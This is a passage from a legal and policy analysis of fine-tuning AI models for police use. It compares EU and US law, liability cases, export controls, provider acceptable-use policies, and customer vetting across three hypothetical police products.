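Under the AI Act, a customer who modifies a general-purpose model could in principle become the provider of a new model as well as of a system. According to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original model. The customer would then have to document its changes, including the new training data, and meet the Act's copyright rules for that data.

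Often the customer can't find out or estimate that figure, because developers don't publish it. The Commission then uses one third of a fixed number of operations instead. The fixed number is 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, and 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

Fine-tuning for the police comes nowhere near this. Suppose that the 40,000 incident reports in the invented cases average 500 tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. That makes 20 million tokens, and five passes through the data make 100 million. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the model's output and four to work out the corrections. For a model with 70 billion parameters:

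6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The fallback threshold, one third of 10²³, is about 3.3 × 10²², or some 800 times the integrator's total. The integrator would need about 79 billion tokens to reach it. If the developer disclosed that it had trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be higher, at about 50,000 times the integrator's total. The integrator's total would be lower still with LoRA, which trains a smaller set of weights.

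The threshold makes sense as a way to spare thousands of small businesses the paperwork required of companies that train large models, but it would be useless as a measure of harm. Cases A and C start from the same 40,000 reports and could take about the same amount of computing, although one drafts paperwork and the other is probably illegal in the EU. The integrator can be far below the threshold and still be the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act.

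### Federal and state duties in the United States

Congress has passed no law on fine-tuning models for the police, but general laws still apply. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a vendor that makes false claims about accuracy.

In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, a category that normally includes law enforcement risk assessments of individuals. The safeguards include testing before use, an assessment of the likely effects and human oversight. Agencies can waive them, and the memorandum exempts national security systems. In a companion memorandum on purchasing, the office told agencies to use contracts that bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. These instructions apply to ICE and its suppliers, but not to city police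 departments.

California has gone furthest on AI-written police reports. SB 524, which became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, requires first drafts to be kept. The report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign a statement that the facts in the report are true. The police agency must keep a record of who used the tool and which recordings it processed. Utah passed a narrower law in 2025 that requires a disclaimer and requires the officer to certify that he or she has checked the report.

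The California law also binds vendors. A vendor may not share, sell or otherwise use the information that a police agency gives it for AI processing, except for that agency's purposes or under a court order. It may still access the data for work such as troubleshooting, improving accuracy or refining the system. An integrator could argue that tuning its general product on one department's reports counts as refining the system, and the department could reply that a product for other departments doesn't serve its own purposes. The department seems to have the better argument, but until a court rules on it, an integrator would be safer getting the department's written consent.

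Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the sole intent of restricting a person's constitutional rights. Hardly any police product is developed or deployed solely for that purpose. The strictest rules are sometimes local. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing unless the city council approves it, and several cities require a council vote before police acquire surveillance technology.

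### Liability for helping

A person harmed by a police tool may want to sue the company behind it as well as the police. In American law, helping someone else to do wrong is called aiding and abetting. It requires an underlying wrong, so a provider can be liable on this ground only when the customer's use is unlawful in some respect.

The Supreme Court set a demanding standard for aiding and abetting in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism statute. They argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms, and that the companies' recommendation software helped it recruit. The court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had offered the group the same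 general service as everyone else.

A self-serve host is in a similar position because it runs the same fine-tuning program on whatever file a customer uploads. But the court left room for a different result where a company provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous. A provider whose engineers spend two months shaping a model for one customer's purpose is harder to describe as an indifferent bystander.

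Cisco, the American networking equipment maker, was sued over that kind of work. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has persecuted since 1999, alleged that Cisco had designed parts of the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system, to find them. According to the complaint, Cisco promised in its marketing material to tailor the technology to the campaign against the movement. Its engineers in San Jose allegedly analysed patterns in members' internet activity so that the system could identify individual users, and later added video surveillance. The plaintiffs said that the police used the results to arrest and torture them. No court has tested these allegations, because the case never reached trial.

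The plaintiffs relied on two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law in American courts, and the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows suits against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. A trial court dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court revived it in 2023. On 23 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ended both claims in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al*.

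Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, held that courts may not create new kinds of claims under the 1789 statute because that power belongs to Congress, so nobody can be liable under it for aiding a violation. On the torture statute, the majority reasoned that "subjects" implies a direct causal link between torturer and victim, and that Congress had not mentioned aiding and abetting. Justices Jackson and Kagan, who dissented on the first point, agreed with the result on the torture statute. Justice Sotomayor, the third dissenter, would have let both claims go ahead.

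The decision did not clear Cisco of the plaintiffs' allegations. It made the degree of customisation irrelevant to these two claims. A company that designs a system around a foreign police force's targets is now as protected from such claims as one that sells standard routers. The decision also removed the threat of large settlements. Few plaintiffs had ever won a final judgment under the 1789 statute, but the Supreme Court noted that many more had obtained such settlements. A provider may still owe victims a remedy under the UN Guiding Principles, but victims cannot enforce those principles in court.

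Congress could still create a right to sue, and foreign courts may hear claims under their own law. In the United States, a person arrested because of a false AI-drafted report can sue the officer under federal civil-rights law. Suing the vendor under that law is harder because the plaintiff must show that the company acted jointly with the police.

### Exports of surveillance technology

Export law can stop a sale before any harm occurs. The EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) governs goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It has a special rule for "cyber-surveillance items", which are products specially designed to covertly surveil people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

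Some of these items are on a control list and always need a licence. For the rest, an exporter needs one if its national authority has told it that the product may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the exporter discovers such a use through its own checks, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. An exporter that makes few checks will find little to report, though the regulation assumes some diligence.

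A general language model isn't specially designed for surveillance, but fine-tuning could make it so. A model that an integrator has tuned to search intercepted messages for dissidents fits the definition much better than its base model does. The list in case C is a weaker fit because it draws on the department's own reports and involves no covert collection. The regulation treats electronic transmission of software as an export, but it is debatable whether the host of a model has exported anything if the weights stay on a server in Dublin and a foreign ministry only sends prompts.

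The United States controls exports of some surveillance and crime-control equipment and also restricts exports to named buyers. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, and several other companies on its Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang, so exporters need a licence to supply them with American technology. Neither American nor European export controls apply to sales to domestic police.

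### Duties by actor, and the three cases

| Actor | EU, now | EU, from 2 December 2027 (police systems) | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Inform companies that build on its general-purpose model | Agree in writing how it will help the integrator of a high-risk system | General consumer-protection and export law |
| Host | Follow data-protection law and the customer's instructions | Make the same kind of written agreement | General law and its contracts |
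| Integrator | Sell no banned system; mark AI-generated text where required | Meet the full duties for a high-risk system | In California, use police data only for the agency's purposes, with some exceptions |
| Police agency | Use no banned system; follow police data-protection law | Oversee the system, keep logs, assess the effect on rights | Obey the constitution; in California and Utah, disclose AI-written reports |

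In the EU, case A is probably not high-risk, because drafting a narrative from an officer's notes neither profiles anyone nor judges the reliability of evidence. A version that commented on a witness's credibility would be judging reliability. The integrator may still have to mark the text as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. This duty has applied to new systems since August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December 2026. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, but writing a first draft is hard to describe as that. In most of the United States, case A is legal without special conditions. California requires the department to keep the first draft, so a provider that demands the same in California is only asking for compliance with the law.

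Case B is harder to classify in the EU. If the tips include emergency calls, the model is high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that classify such calls or set priorities for sending police. Otherwise, the classification depends on what the score measures. The Commission says the entry on evidence does not cover software that prioritizes incoming child-abuse images, because the software does not judge their reliability. But the model in case B is trained on what each incident turned out to be, so it will rank tips that resemble past false alarms low, which comes close to judging whether a tip is believable. A careful integrator should treat the system as high-risk and prepare for December 2027. American law imposes no specific duty on a city department that uses the system or on the department's supplier.

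Case C is probably illegal in the EU already. The model predicts people's future conduct by automatically processing personal data, and no facts link the victims, witnesses and people whom officers let go to a crime. The integrator would break the ban by selling the system, and the police would break it by using the system. The host's position is less certain, because providing a fine-tuning service is not the same as selling the finished system. The integrator could try to avoid the ban by limiting the product to people already convicted or detained on suspicion, and by making the score one part of an officer's assessment. In its examples, the Commission treats tools of that kind as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

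In most American cities, the department could buy the full list today. An officer who stopped someone only because of a high score would probably violate the Fourth Amendment, which requires reasonable suspicion. But the amendment does not prevent the department from keeping the list or the integrator from selling it, so in much of the country the only rule against the sale would be one the provider writes into its contract.

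## Writing the acceptable-use policy

Providers put such rules in an acceptable-use policy, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do with a model. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, contrasts it with a model card, which describes a model's intended uses but binds no one. A provider can suspend a customer who breaks the policy even if the customer has broken no law, so the policy is the obvious place to deal with lawful but objectionable uses. However, the drafter has to describe those uses without much help from statutes, and wording borrowed from statutes tends to permit them.

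### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman read the April 2024 policies of 30 developers line by line and listed every distinct use that any developer banned, which produced 127 categories. Klyman then checked each policy against the list, marking a category 1 if the policy named it and 0 if it did not. Differences in verb did not create separate categories, so bans on generating spam and on distributing it both counted as spam. Klyman marked a category 1 only if the policy's wording was nearly identical to the category's.

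Of the 30 policies, 26 banned misinformation, 26 banned harassment and only seven banned surveillance. Klyman names Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the research institute AI2, whose clause singled out military surveillance. All 30 developers banned illegal content, but that doesn't restrict lawful uses. The count is a poor guide to restrictions on police work, because one worded unusually would not have been grouped with the others. It is also out of date, since new Anthropic and OpenAI policies took effect in November 2026.

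### Purpose, technique, customer or effect

The bluntest kind of rule excludes a type of customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) came close to this by banning every official law-enforcement application, with two exceptions. Police could use Claude for back-office work, such as training, accounting and summarising documents, and for analysing data to find missing people.

A provider can apply a rule like that as soon as it knows who the customer is. But Anthropic conceded in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that exceptions in its policy sometimes made it hard to understand which uses it permitted. The company rewrote the language and said the rewrite did not change what was allowed.

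Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, does not exclude any industry as such. It bans purposes instead. Among other things, customers may not use Claude to:

- make or suggest decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice, including decisions to investigate, charge or arrest;
- target or track people or their property without their consent, whether live or by analysing data collected earlier, with predictive policing and facial recognition as examples;
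- score people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying them or getting their consent;
- compile dossiers on people in order to harass, surveil or harm them;
- build or improve the surveillance capabilities of tools designed for the banned kinds of surveillance.

Anthropic expressly allows tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account. It also allows aggregated or anonymised analysis, content moderation, authorised security research, journalism, and legal research and analysis by police and courts, as long as none of these serves a banned purpose.

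The 2024 policy prohibited any police use that Anthropic had not anticipated unless it fitted an exception, whereas the 2026 version allows such a use unless it fits a ban. The text is otherwise more explicit. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications and says that the company drew on cases of misuse, including surveillance, from the past year. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that clarifications matter too, because a customer or a company's own lawyers can now cite the explicit wording against a product team. The word "property", for instance, appears to cover licence-plate readers, which track cars and are not on the EU's high-risk list.

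A drafter can also ban a technique. Microsoft's rules on facial recognition began with a promise Brad Smith made in June 2020, after IBM and Amazon took similar steps (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services bans facial recognition by or for any state or local police department in the United States, and the ban doesn't lapse if Congress passes the national law Smith was waiting for. The code also forbids police anywhere in the world to use real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

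These clauses bar certain types of customer from using certain techniques, and both limits leave gaps. ICE is a federal agency, so the ban on state and local police does not cover it. A police force in London could use fixed cameras without breaking either clause, although Microsoft requires its approval before any customer identifies people by their faces. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reports that an earlier version of the terms for Microsoft's OpenAI service barred all users from identifying people by face, and that a later update named American police specifically.

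A ban on a technique such as face matching is fairly easy to check, because the software is recognisable whatever the customer says about it. But the ban is also narrow. None of the invented cases uses anyone's face, and the ranked list of people that the model in case C produces could still do a great deal of harm.

Finally, a policy can ban uses by their effect. Anthropic prohibits any law-enforcement application that "violates or impairs" people's liberty, civil liberties or human rights, and Microsoft prohibits use in any manner that can harm individuals, organisations or society. Read literally, Anthropic's clause would rule out a tool that helps police make a lawful arrest, since every arrest impairs someone's liberty. Nobody can intend that, so the clause means whatever the provider decides when a dispute comes up. Klyman complains more generally that developers alone decide what is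 acceptable. A ban on effects is useful for covering harms the drafter didn't foresee, but an integrator can't plan a product around it.

### A ban, a human reviewer or prior approval

After describing a use, the drafter can forbid it, allow it if a person reviews the result, or allow it only with the provider's permission.

Anthropic requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations in fields such as medicine, credit and housing. The reviewer must have the authority to change the output, and the people affected must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic bans using its models to suggest law-enforcement decisions, even if a person reviews the suggestions.

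This leads to some odd results. Determining someone's immigration or asylum status is on the list, so an agency may use Claude to recommend who gets asylum if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the applicant learns that AI was involved. The same agency presumably may not use it to suggest whom to detain, although a lawyer could dispute even that because immigration detention is a civil matter in American law. A police use that falls just short of a "decision" may also escape both the ban and the duty to have a qualified reviewer.

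OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit anyone from using its services for law-enforcement purposes without the company's review and approval. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. It may require written terms, and an approval covers only the partner, use and conditions specified in it.

This is a return to an older practice. According to its changelog, OpenAI reviewed developers' applications in general until October 2022, when it stopped requiring developers to wait for approval. About two weeks later, it dropped the requirement to register applications. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* required approval for national security and intelligence uses but not for law enforcement. On its face, the new rule applies to individual officers as well as integrators, so an officer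 who uses a free ChatGPT account to edit a narrative now needs OpenAI's approval, though few are likely to apply for it.

Requiring approval, unlike a ban, lets a provider distinguish good police products from bad ones and attach conditions. But a member of the public who reads OpenAI's policy learns that police need permission, not what OpenAI will permit. How well the rule works depends on who reviews the applications and what they ask.

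Human review is the weakest of these options for police work, because a human is nearly always involved already. An officer signs the report in case A, staff read the tips that the model ranks in case B, and someone decides whom to watch in case C. OpenAI (2025) required human review when customers automated high-stakes decisions in law enforcement. The 2026 version covers high-stakes "actions", including submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights. But a department that has its officers sign every report would satisfy either version.

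Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* also bans automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk domains unless a human supervises them. Its examples of these domains include employment, housing, social welfare and "legal", but not law enforcement. The list isn't exhaustive, so Google could still apply the rule to the police. An integrator would have to ask Google to find out whether the rule covers its policing tool.

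### Who must comply, and what counts as use

A provider usually has a contract with the integrator, but the person typing the query is a police officer who has never seen the policy. Anthropic therefore applies its policy to the end users of products built on Claude, and to customers who reach Claude through a cloud company. Microsoft similarly binds its customers and anyone who uses a service through them.

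This wording probably gives the provider little claim against the officer, who never agreed to it. It mainly gives the provider grounds to cut off the integrator when a police department misuses the product. If that threat seems too drastic to be credible, a drafter can also require the integrator to copy the restrictions into its own contract with the department. The integrator could then suspend one department without the provider having to shut down the product for all of them.

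An integrator may have to follow the policies of both the company that hosts a model and the company that developed it. Microsoft applies its code of conduct even to models on its platform that it does not provide, so a police product that runs on Claude there must comply with both Microsoft's code and Anthropic's policy.

Developers' policies can differ widely. Klyman compared pairs of developers by the share of the 127 categories on which they made the same choice, either to ban the use or not to mention it. Amazon's cloud distributed models from Anthropic and six other developers, including Amazon itself, and Anthropic scored below 0.6 with each of the six, meaning it differed from each on at least 51 categories. This is partly because some developers ban many more uses than others. Anthropic banned the most categories, 69, while the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates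 banned six. Even if Anthropic had banned all six of those, the two would have differed on 63 categories and scored about 0.5. Still, a host that carries models from many developers has several quite different sets of rules to apply, and Klyman saw little evidence that hosts had built the means to apply them.

The policy should cover building a tool as well as running one. Suppose the integrator in case C gives Claude no names and instead asks it to write an ordinary program that counts and weighs each person's appearances in past reports. The program then produces the list. Claude has predicted nothing, so a ban on using it for predictive policing might not apply. Anthropic's clause on building and improving surveillance tools is meant for cases like this. The clause is limited to tools designed for banned surveillance, so it does not apply to a company that sells general database software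 and has some police customers.

OpenAI has no such clause in its rules on policing and privacy. It would have to argue that writing the program is itself a use of its services for crime prediction. That reading is reasonable, but an integrator would contest it. OpenAI's rules on training other models would not help much either. They forbid customers to use OpenAI's models to label or select training data only for models meant as alternatives to its own, and a small model that scores the residents of one city is not a realistic alternative to ChatGPT. Anthropic's rule is broader and forbids customers to train any AI model on Claude's output without authorisation.

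None of the police clauses of Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft depends on whether the customer fine-tunes a model or only prompts it.

### Words that let a lawful use through

Some common words in these policies protect people from stalkers and criminals but do little when the user is a police force.

"Unlawful" is the plainest example. Microsoft bans unlawful tracking and surveillance, so the ban doesn't apply to a police force that has a warrant or doesn't need one. Microsoft's more important second clause bans ongoing surveillance and persistent tracking of a person without valid consent, even when they are lawful. But a department that searches its old reports once for everything about one resident could argue that the search was neither ongoing nor persistent. Anthropic's phrase about data collected earlier covers such a search.

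Google's policy bans tracking or monitoring people "without their consent", which would cover most police surveillance. Its example of a violation involving personal data and biometrics is weaker, because it covers only use "without legally-required consent". The example doesn't apply if the law lets police use someone's data without asking. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the rewrite introduced no new policies and didn't change enforcement.

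None of these providers defines "consent" in its clauses on tracking, so the term could cover people who had little real choice. A prisoner who picks up the telephone hears a warning that the company records the call, and American courts have often treated staying on the line as consent to the recording. A company such as Securus could therefore say that prisoners have agreed to the scanning of their calls, even though they could refuse only by not phoning their families. A drafter who wants to exclude that kind of consent could define consent as agreement that a person can refuse without losing the service.

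The effect of an authorisation requirement depends on who must give the authorisation. Anthropic's computer security rules ban tools that intercept communications without authorisation from the system's owner. A prison telephone company owns its system and can authorise itself, so only Anthropic's separate surveillance rules protect the prisoner. OpenAI bans profiling and monitoring people's private information without "their" authorisation, and police rarely have authorisation from the people they monitor.

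OpenAI and Microsoft both ban predicting crime based solely on profiling or personal traits. The word "solely" comes from the EU's AI Act or its drafts, and an integrator can try to get around it by adding another input, such as an officer's opinion. Microsoft also copied the Act's exception for systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Both companies also have a broader clause that doesn't contain the word "solely". OpenAI bans evaluating or classifying people based on their social behaviour or personal traits, including by profiling, and Microsoft bans predictive profiling that would lead to harmful treatment. These clauses are therefore more useful against case C than the ones that mention crime.

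Providers can also deliberately make an exception for lawful police work. Microsoft generally forbids inferring sensitive information about people without their explicit consent, but it allows lawful use by police who are subject to judicial oversight, in a jurisdiction with a fair and independent judiciary. This exception applies the argument for deferring to democratic institutions, but a statute permitting the use is not enough to qualify. Microsoft still has to decide which countries' courts are fair, and that decision is awkward to explain to a customer.

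| Use | Anthropic (November 2026) | OpenAI (November 2026) | Microsoft (April 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police work in general | Allowed unless a ban applies | Needs approval | Allowed unless a ban applies |
| Suggesting whom to investigate or arrest | Banned | Needs approval, and human review if high-stakes | Needs human oversight |
| Predicting who will offend | Banned as predictive policing | Banned if based solely on traits or profiling; profiling also banned more broadly | Banned if based solely on traits or profiling, with an exception; harmful predictive profiling also banned |
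| Tracking people | Banned without consent, even in stored data | Monitoring private information banned without the person's authorisation | Banned if unlawful, or if ongoing or persistent without consent |
| Facial recognition | Banned for tracking people without consent | Live identification in public banned; face databases need consent | Banned for US state and local police, and on mobile cameras for all police |
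| Building surveillance tools | Banned if designed for banned surveillance | No separate clause | No separate clause |

### The three cases under two policies

Suppose the integrator builds all three products twice, once on Claude and once on an OpenAI model. Both companies can make exceptions for government customers, but these are the results under their general rules.

Case A, the model that drafts reports, probably complies with Anthropic's policy. It turns an officer's notes into a narrative, which doesn't track anyone or suggest whom to arrest, since the officer has already decided. That would change if the model also recommended a charge. The policy doesn't require the integrator to keep first drafts or tell the defence about the AI, and its rules on qualified reviewers don't appear to apply. OpenAI is stricter. Writing a police report is a law-enforcement purpose, so the integrator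 needs OpenAI's approval before it starts, and OpenAI could make keeping drafts a condition.

The two policies differ most on case B. Ranking tips by urgency suggests what the police should investigate first, and Anthropic bans suggesting decisions to investigate. The integrator could reply that the model only orders a reading queue and that staff decide what to do about each tip, which might be persuasive if staff read every tip the same day. But if low-ranked tips wait for weeks, a low score in effect means that nobody will investigate them for now. Anthropic's general policy therefore probably forbids case B, however well the model works. OpenAI could approve it if the integrator ranks the tips and doesn't profile the people named in them.

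Requiring OpenAI's approval suits this case better than a flat ban, which would rule out a well-tested model with a maximum waiting time along with the careless versions. This advantage disappears if OpenAI approves the careless versions too.

Both policies forbid case C, but OpenAI's leaves more room for argument. Anthropic bans predictive policing by name, as well as suggesting whom to investigate and tracking people through stored data. An integrator would have to get around every one of these clauses. Under OpenAI's policy, it could argue that past incident reports are facts about events rather than personal traits, so the prediction is not based "solely" on traits or profiling. OpenAI's broader clause on classifying people should defeat that argument, since the product sorts people by what police have written about their behaviour. OpenAI says customers may "never" use its services this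 way, but it reserves the right to grant exceptions to "certain restrictions" without saying which.

To leave less room for argument about case C, a provider could write something like: "You may not use the service, or anything you build with it, to score, rank or list identifiable people by how likely they are to commit an offence. This applies even if the law permits it, the people have consented or a human reviews the result." The clause covers tools built with the service and avoids the word "solely", and its second sentence rules out the usual defences. It would also bar a police unit from working out which violent partners are most likely to attack again, a use that many opponents of case C might support. The provider could allow that use by written approval, but would then need a way to check that the unit was telling the truth about what it was building.

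## Checking the customer and the stated purpose

A police unit that wants to score violent partners can easily prove its identity, but it is much harder for it to prove that it will score no one else. Most customer checks proposed for AI companies establish who the customer is, because the idea comes from banking, where the main thing to find is often a hidden owner. Police departments don't hide who they are, so a provider has to find out what they want the model for.

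### How banks check customers

American law requires banks to identify each new customer and verify the details. If the customer is a company, the bank also has to identify the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. The bank rates each customer's risk, examines riskier ones more closely, monitors accounts and reports suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.

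*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how long banks took to comply with reporting rules. Regulators did not enforce the rules from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split larger sums across days or accounts. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime.

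A bank can check a customer's stated business against its deposits. If a car wash that claims to take in $5,000 a week deposits $50,000, the bank can see the problem without asking anyone. A company that hosts a model can count the words it processes, but that count may not show whether the model is drafting reports or ranking people.

Reporting to the government doesn't work well here either, because a police department that uses a model lawfully has committed no offence and is itself part of the government. The provider has to decide for itself what to do about anything it finds.

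### Identity and computing power

An AI host can check who a customer is, how much computing it buys and what it will use the model for. Company registers help with identity, and the host's own bills show how much computing the customer buys. To learn the purpose, the host relies heavily on what the customer says.

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check customers who buy enough computing to train a leading model. They suggested an initial threshold equal to the amount used for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Customers above the threshold would name their directors and owners, describe their purpose in general terms and, where relevant, give details of anyone they sublet the computing to. The cloud company would watch for usage that did not fit the stated purpose and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government,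 for example because of strong links to a country of concern or unclear funding.

Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could apply such a threshold easily. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, it does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, or about 14 million chip-hours. The fine-tuning job in the invented cases takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 29 chip-hours. At a few dollars per chip-hour, training the model that ranks people would cost the integrator about $100.

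Egan and Heim set the threshold high to spare ordinary developers. They were worried about foreign militaries and dangerous new capabilities, not police software, so they did not design their scheme to catch a job like this one. A government that adopted the scheme would still need another way to address this problem.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). The department wanted to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services, including to train large AI models.

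The department took comments until 29 April 2024 and appears never to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In December 2026, Microsoft's Brad Smith was still asking the government to require cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

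A narrower rule did take effect on 19 November 2026, as part of export controls aimed mainly at China. It requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and certain other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

An American integrator with an American police customer would pass all of these checks because it is properly registered, its owners are not on any sanctions list, and its fine-tuning job is tiny. A reviewer might even find the police contract reassuring.

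A customer's identity is still worth checking because it can indicate the customer's purpose. A start-up with a bland name may turn out to belong to a prison telephone company, and the provider would then know what to ask about the intended use.

### Standards for selling surveillance equipment

In 2011, the digital-rights group EFF published *How Technology Companies Can Avoid Being "Repression’s Little Helper"*, a set of standards for companies that sell surveillance equipment to foreign governments. It urged them to investigate the buyer before and during a sale, and to withdraw if they found credible concerns that their technology would help violate human rights. EFF later extended the standards to cover sales to American agencies, after employees at Google, Microsoft and Amazon objected to their companies' work for police and immigration enforcement.

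Under the extended standards, the company starts by reviewing what the buyer and the company's own sales staff say about the product in presentations, specifications and requests for technical support. For AI, it must also review the training data and find out what questions the agency will use the system to answer. These checks suit fine-tuning well because support requests can reveal what a customer is building. If an integrator described case C as "records management" but asked the host's support desk how to group incident reports by person, the request would show that the description was misleading.

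The company then looks at the agency's legal powers and its record. EFF suggests using press reports and the Justice Department's investigations of individual police forces, such as its investigation of the police in Ferguson, Missouri. For sales within the United States, the company also checks whether local rules give the community a say in which surveillance technology its police may use. If there are no such rules, EFF wants the company to decline the sale until there are.

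EFF lists several other grounds for refusal. One is that the agency won't confirm the intended use in the contract or won't allow audits. Another is that the system cannot give people due process, for instance because nobody affected by a decision could find out how the system reached it.

EFF defines the abuses to look for mainly as violations of law, including human-rights and civil-liberties law, so the definition could exclude a lawful use that many people oppose. The requirement for local control fills much of this gap because it applies whether or not the purchase is legal.

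EFF exempts general-purpose technology unless the company has a clear reason to believe that someone will use it for surveillance. A developer could therefore release a base model without investigating every user. But EFF's standard covers customisation, as well as sales through an integrator if the company knows or should know that a government agency will receive the product. A host that tunes a model for a known police contractor would have trouble claiming the exemption.

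On 30 September 2020, the US State Department issued guidance for American businesses whose products could help foreign governments with surveillance. The guidance is voluntary, with eight steps and a list of "red flags", according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. ArentFox Schiff's *US State Department Seeks Feedback on Amorphous Human Rights Due Diligence* lists several checks from the 2019 draft. The seller was to consider how a government might misuse the product, examine the agency's human-rights record and the country's surveillance laws, and look into any distributors and resellers. EFF (2019) called the draft "an excellent template" and proposed no changes.

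The guidance covers only foreign governments. A company that followed it exactly would examine the police in Lyon but not the police in Denver, although the French police work under much stricter rules on AI. The method does not require this limit, so a host could apply the same checks to an American department, whose records would be easier to get.

### What AI companies ask for in 2026

AI companies have begun to check users' identities. Anthropic asks some Claude users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, which an outside firm, Persona, checks. In its help page *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who the user is. A spokesperson said a related change to the privacy policy applied to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to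 require government ID for some users* (2026).

An identity check may stop a banned user from coming back under another name, but it does little about lawful police use. An officer who tidies up reports on a private account can pass the check with a driving licence, which doesn't show the holder's job.

Approval requirements, such as Microsoft's for facial recognition and OpenAI's for law enforcement, come closer to checking the customer's purpose. But OpenAI's usage policy does not specify what evidence an applicant must supply. If OpenAI relies on the applicant's own description, approval will do little to screen out applicants who misstate their purpose.

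In November 2026, OpenAI also began requiring approval for "model-access intermediaries", services that give other people direct access to its models. These include model routers and AI gateways, which pass a customer's requests to one of several models. An approved intermediary must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and enforce the rules consistently across its services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

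The rule makes it harder for a police contractor to reach a model through a middleman that doesn't vet its customers. It does not apply to an application that uses a model for its own features, so the report-writing product in case A would not need this approval. It would still need the one for law enforcement. If the integrator added a chat window where officers could type any request, the product would start to look like direct access.

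### A procedure for the three cases

A provider could begin by asking every fine-tuning customer what the model will produce, who will act on the output, whom it is about and how it may affect those people. Most customers would finish in a few minutes. A staff member would take over if the answers mentioned police, prisons, immigration enforcement or intelligence, or if they didn't but the customer's website or ownership suggested such work.

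The reviewer then needs documents. Egan and Heim concede that a cloud company can collect statements of purpose but may struggle to verify them. The purpose of a police product is easier to check than most because public agencies usually document their purchases. There may be a call for bids, a contract that describes the work and the minutes of a council meeting. The reviewer can compare what the integrator told the host with what it promised the department. If the integrator wrote "records management" on the host's form but the contract is for "a list of our most prolific offenders", the host can end its review there.

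| | Case A: drafting reports | Case B: ranking tips | Case C: ranking people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Does the model suggest charges or comment on witnesses? Who keeps the first draft? | What happens to low-ranked tips? How did the integrator set the priorities? | Does any output attach a score or rank to an identifiable person? |
| Documents | Contract, sample draft, retention settings, the department's consent to the use of its reports | The same contract and consent, test results by neighbourhood, written maximum waiting time | Contract and sample output, which should be enough to refuse |
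| Signs of a changed purpose | New fields for charges or credibility; searches of other databases | Past records of the people named in tips; staff closing low-ranked tips unread | A refused customer returning with a "case-linking" or "officer safety" tool built on the same data |
| When to check again | At each new function, and once a year | After three months of real use, then at each retraining | At any new application from the same customer or owner |

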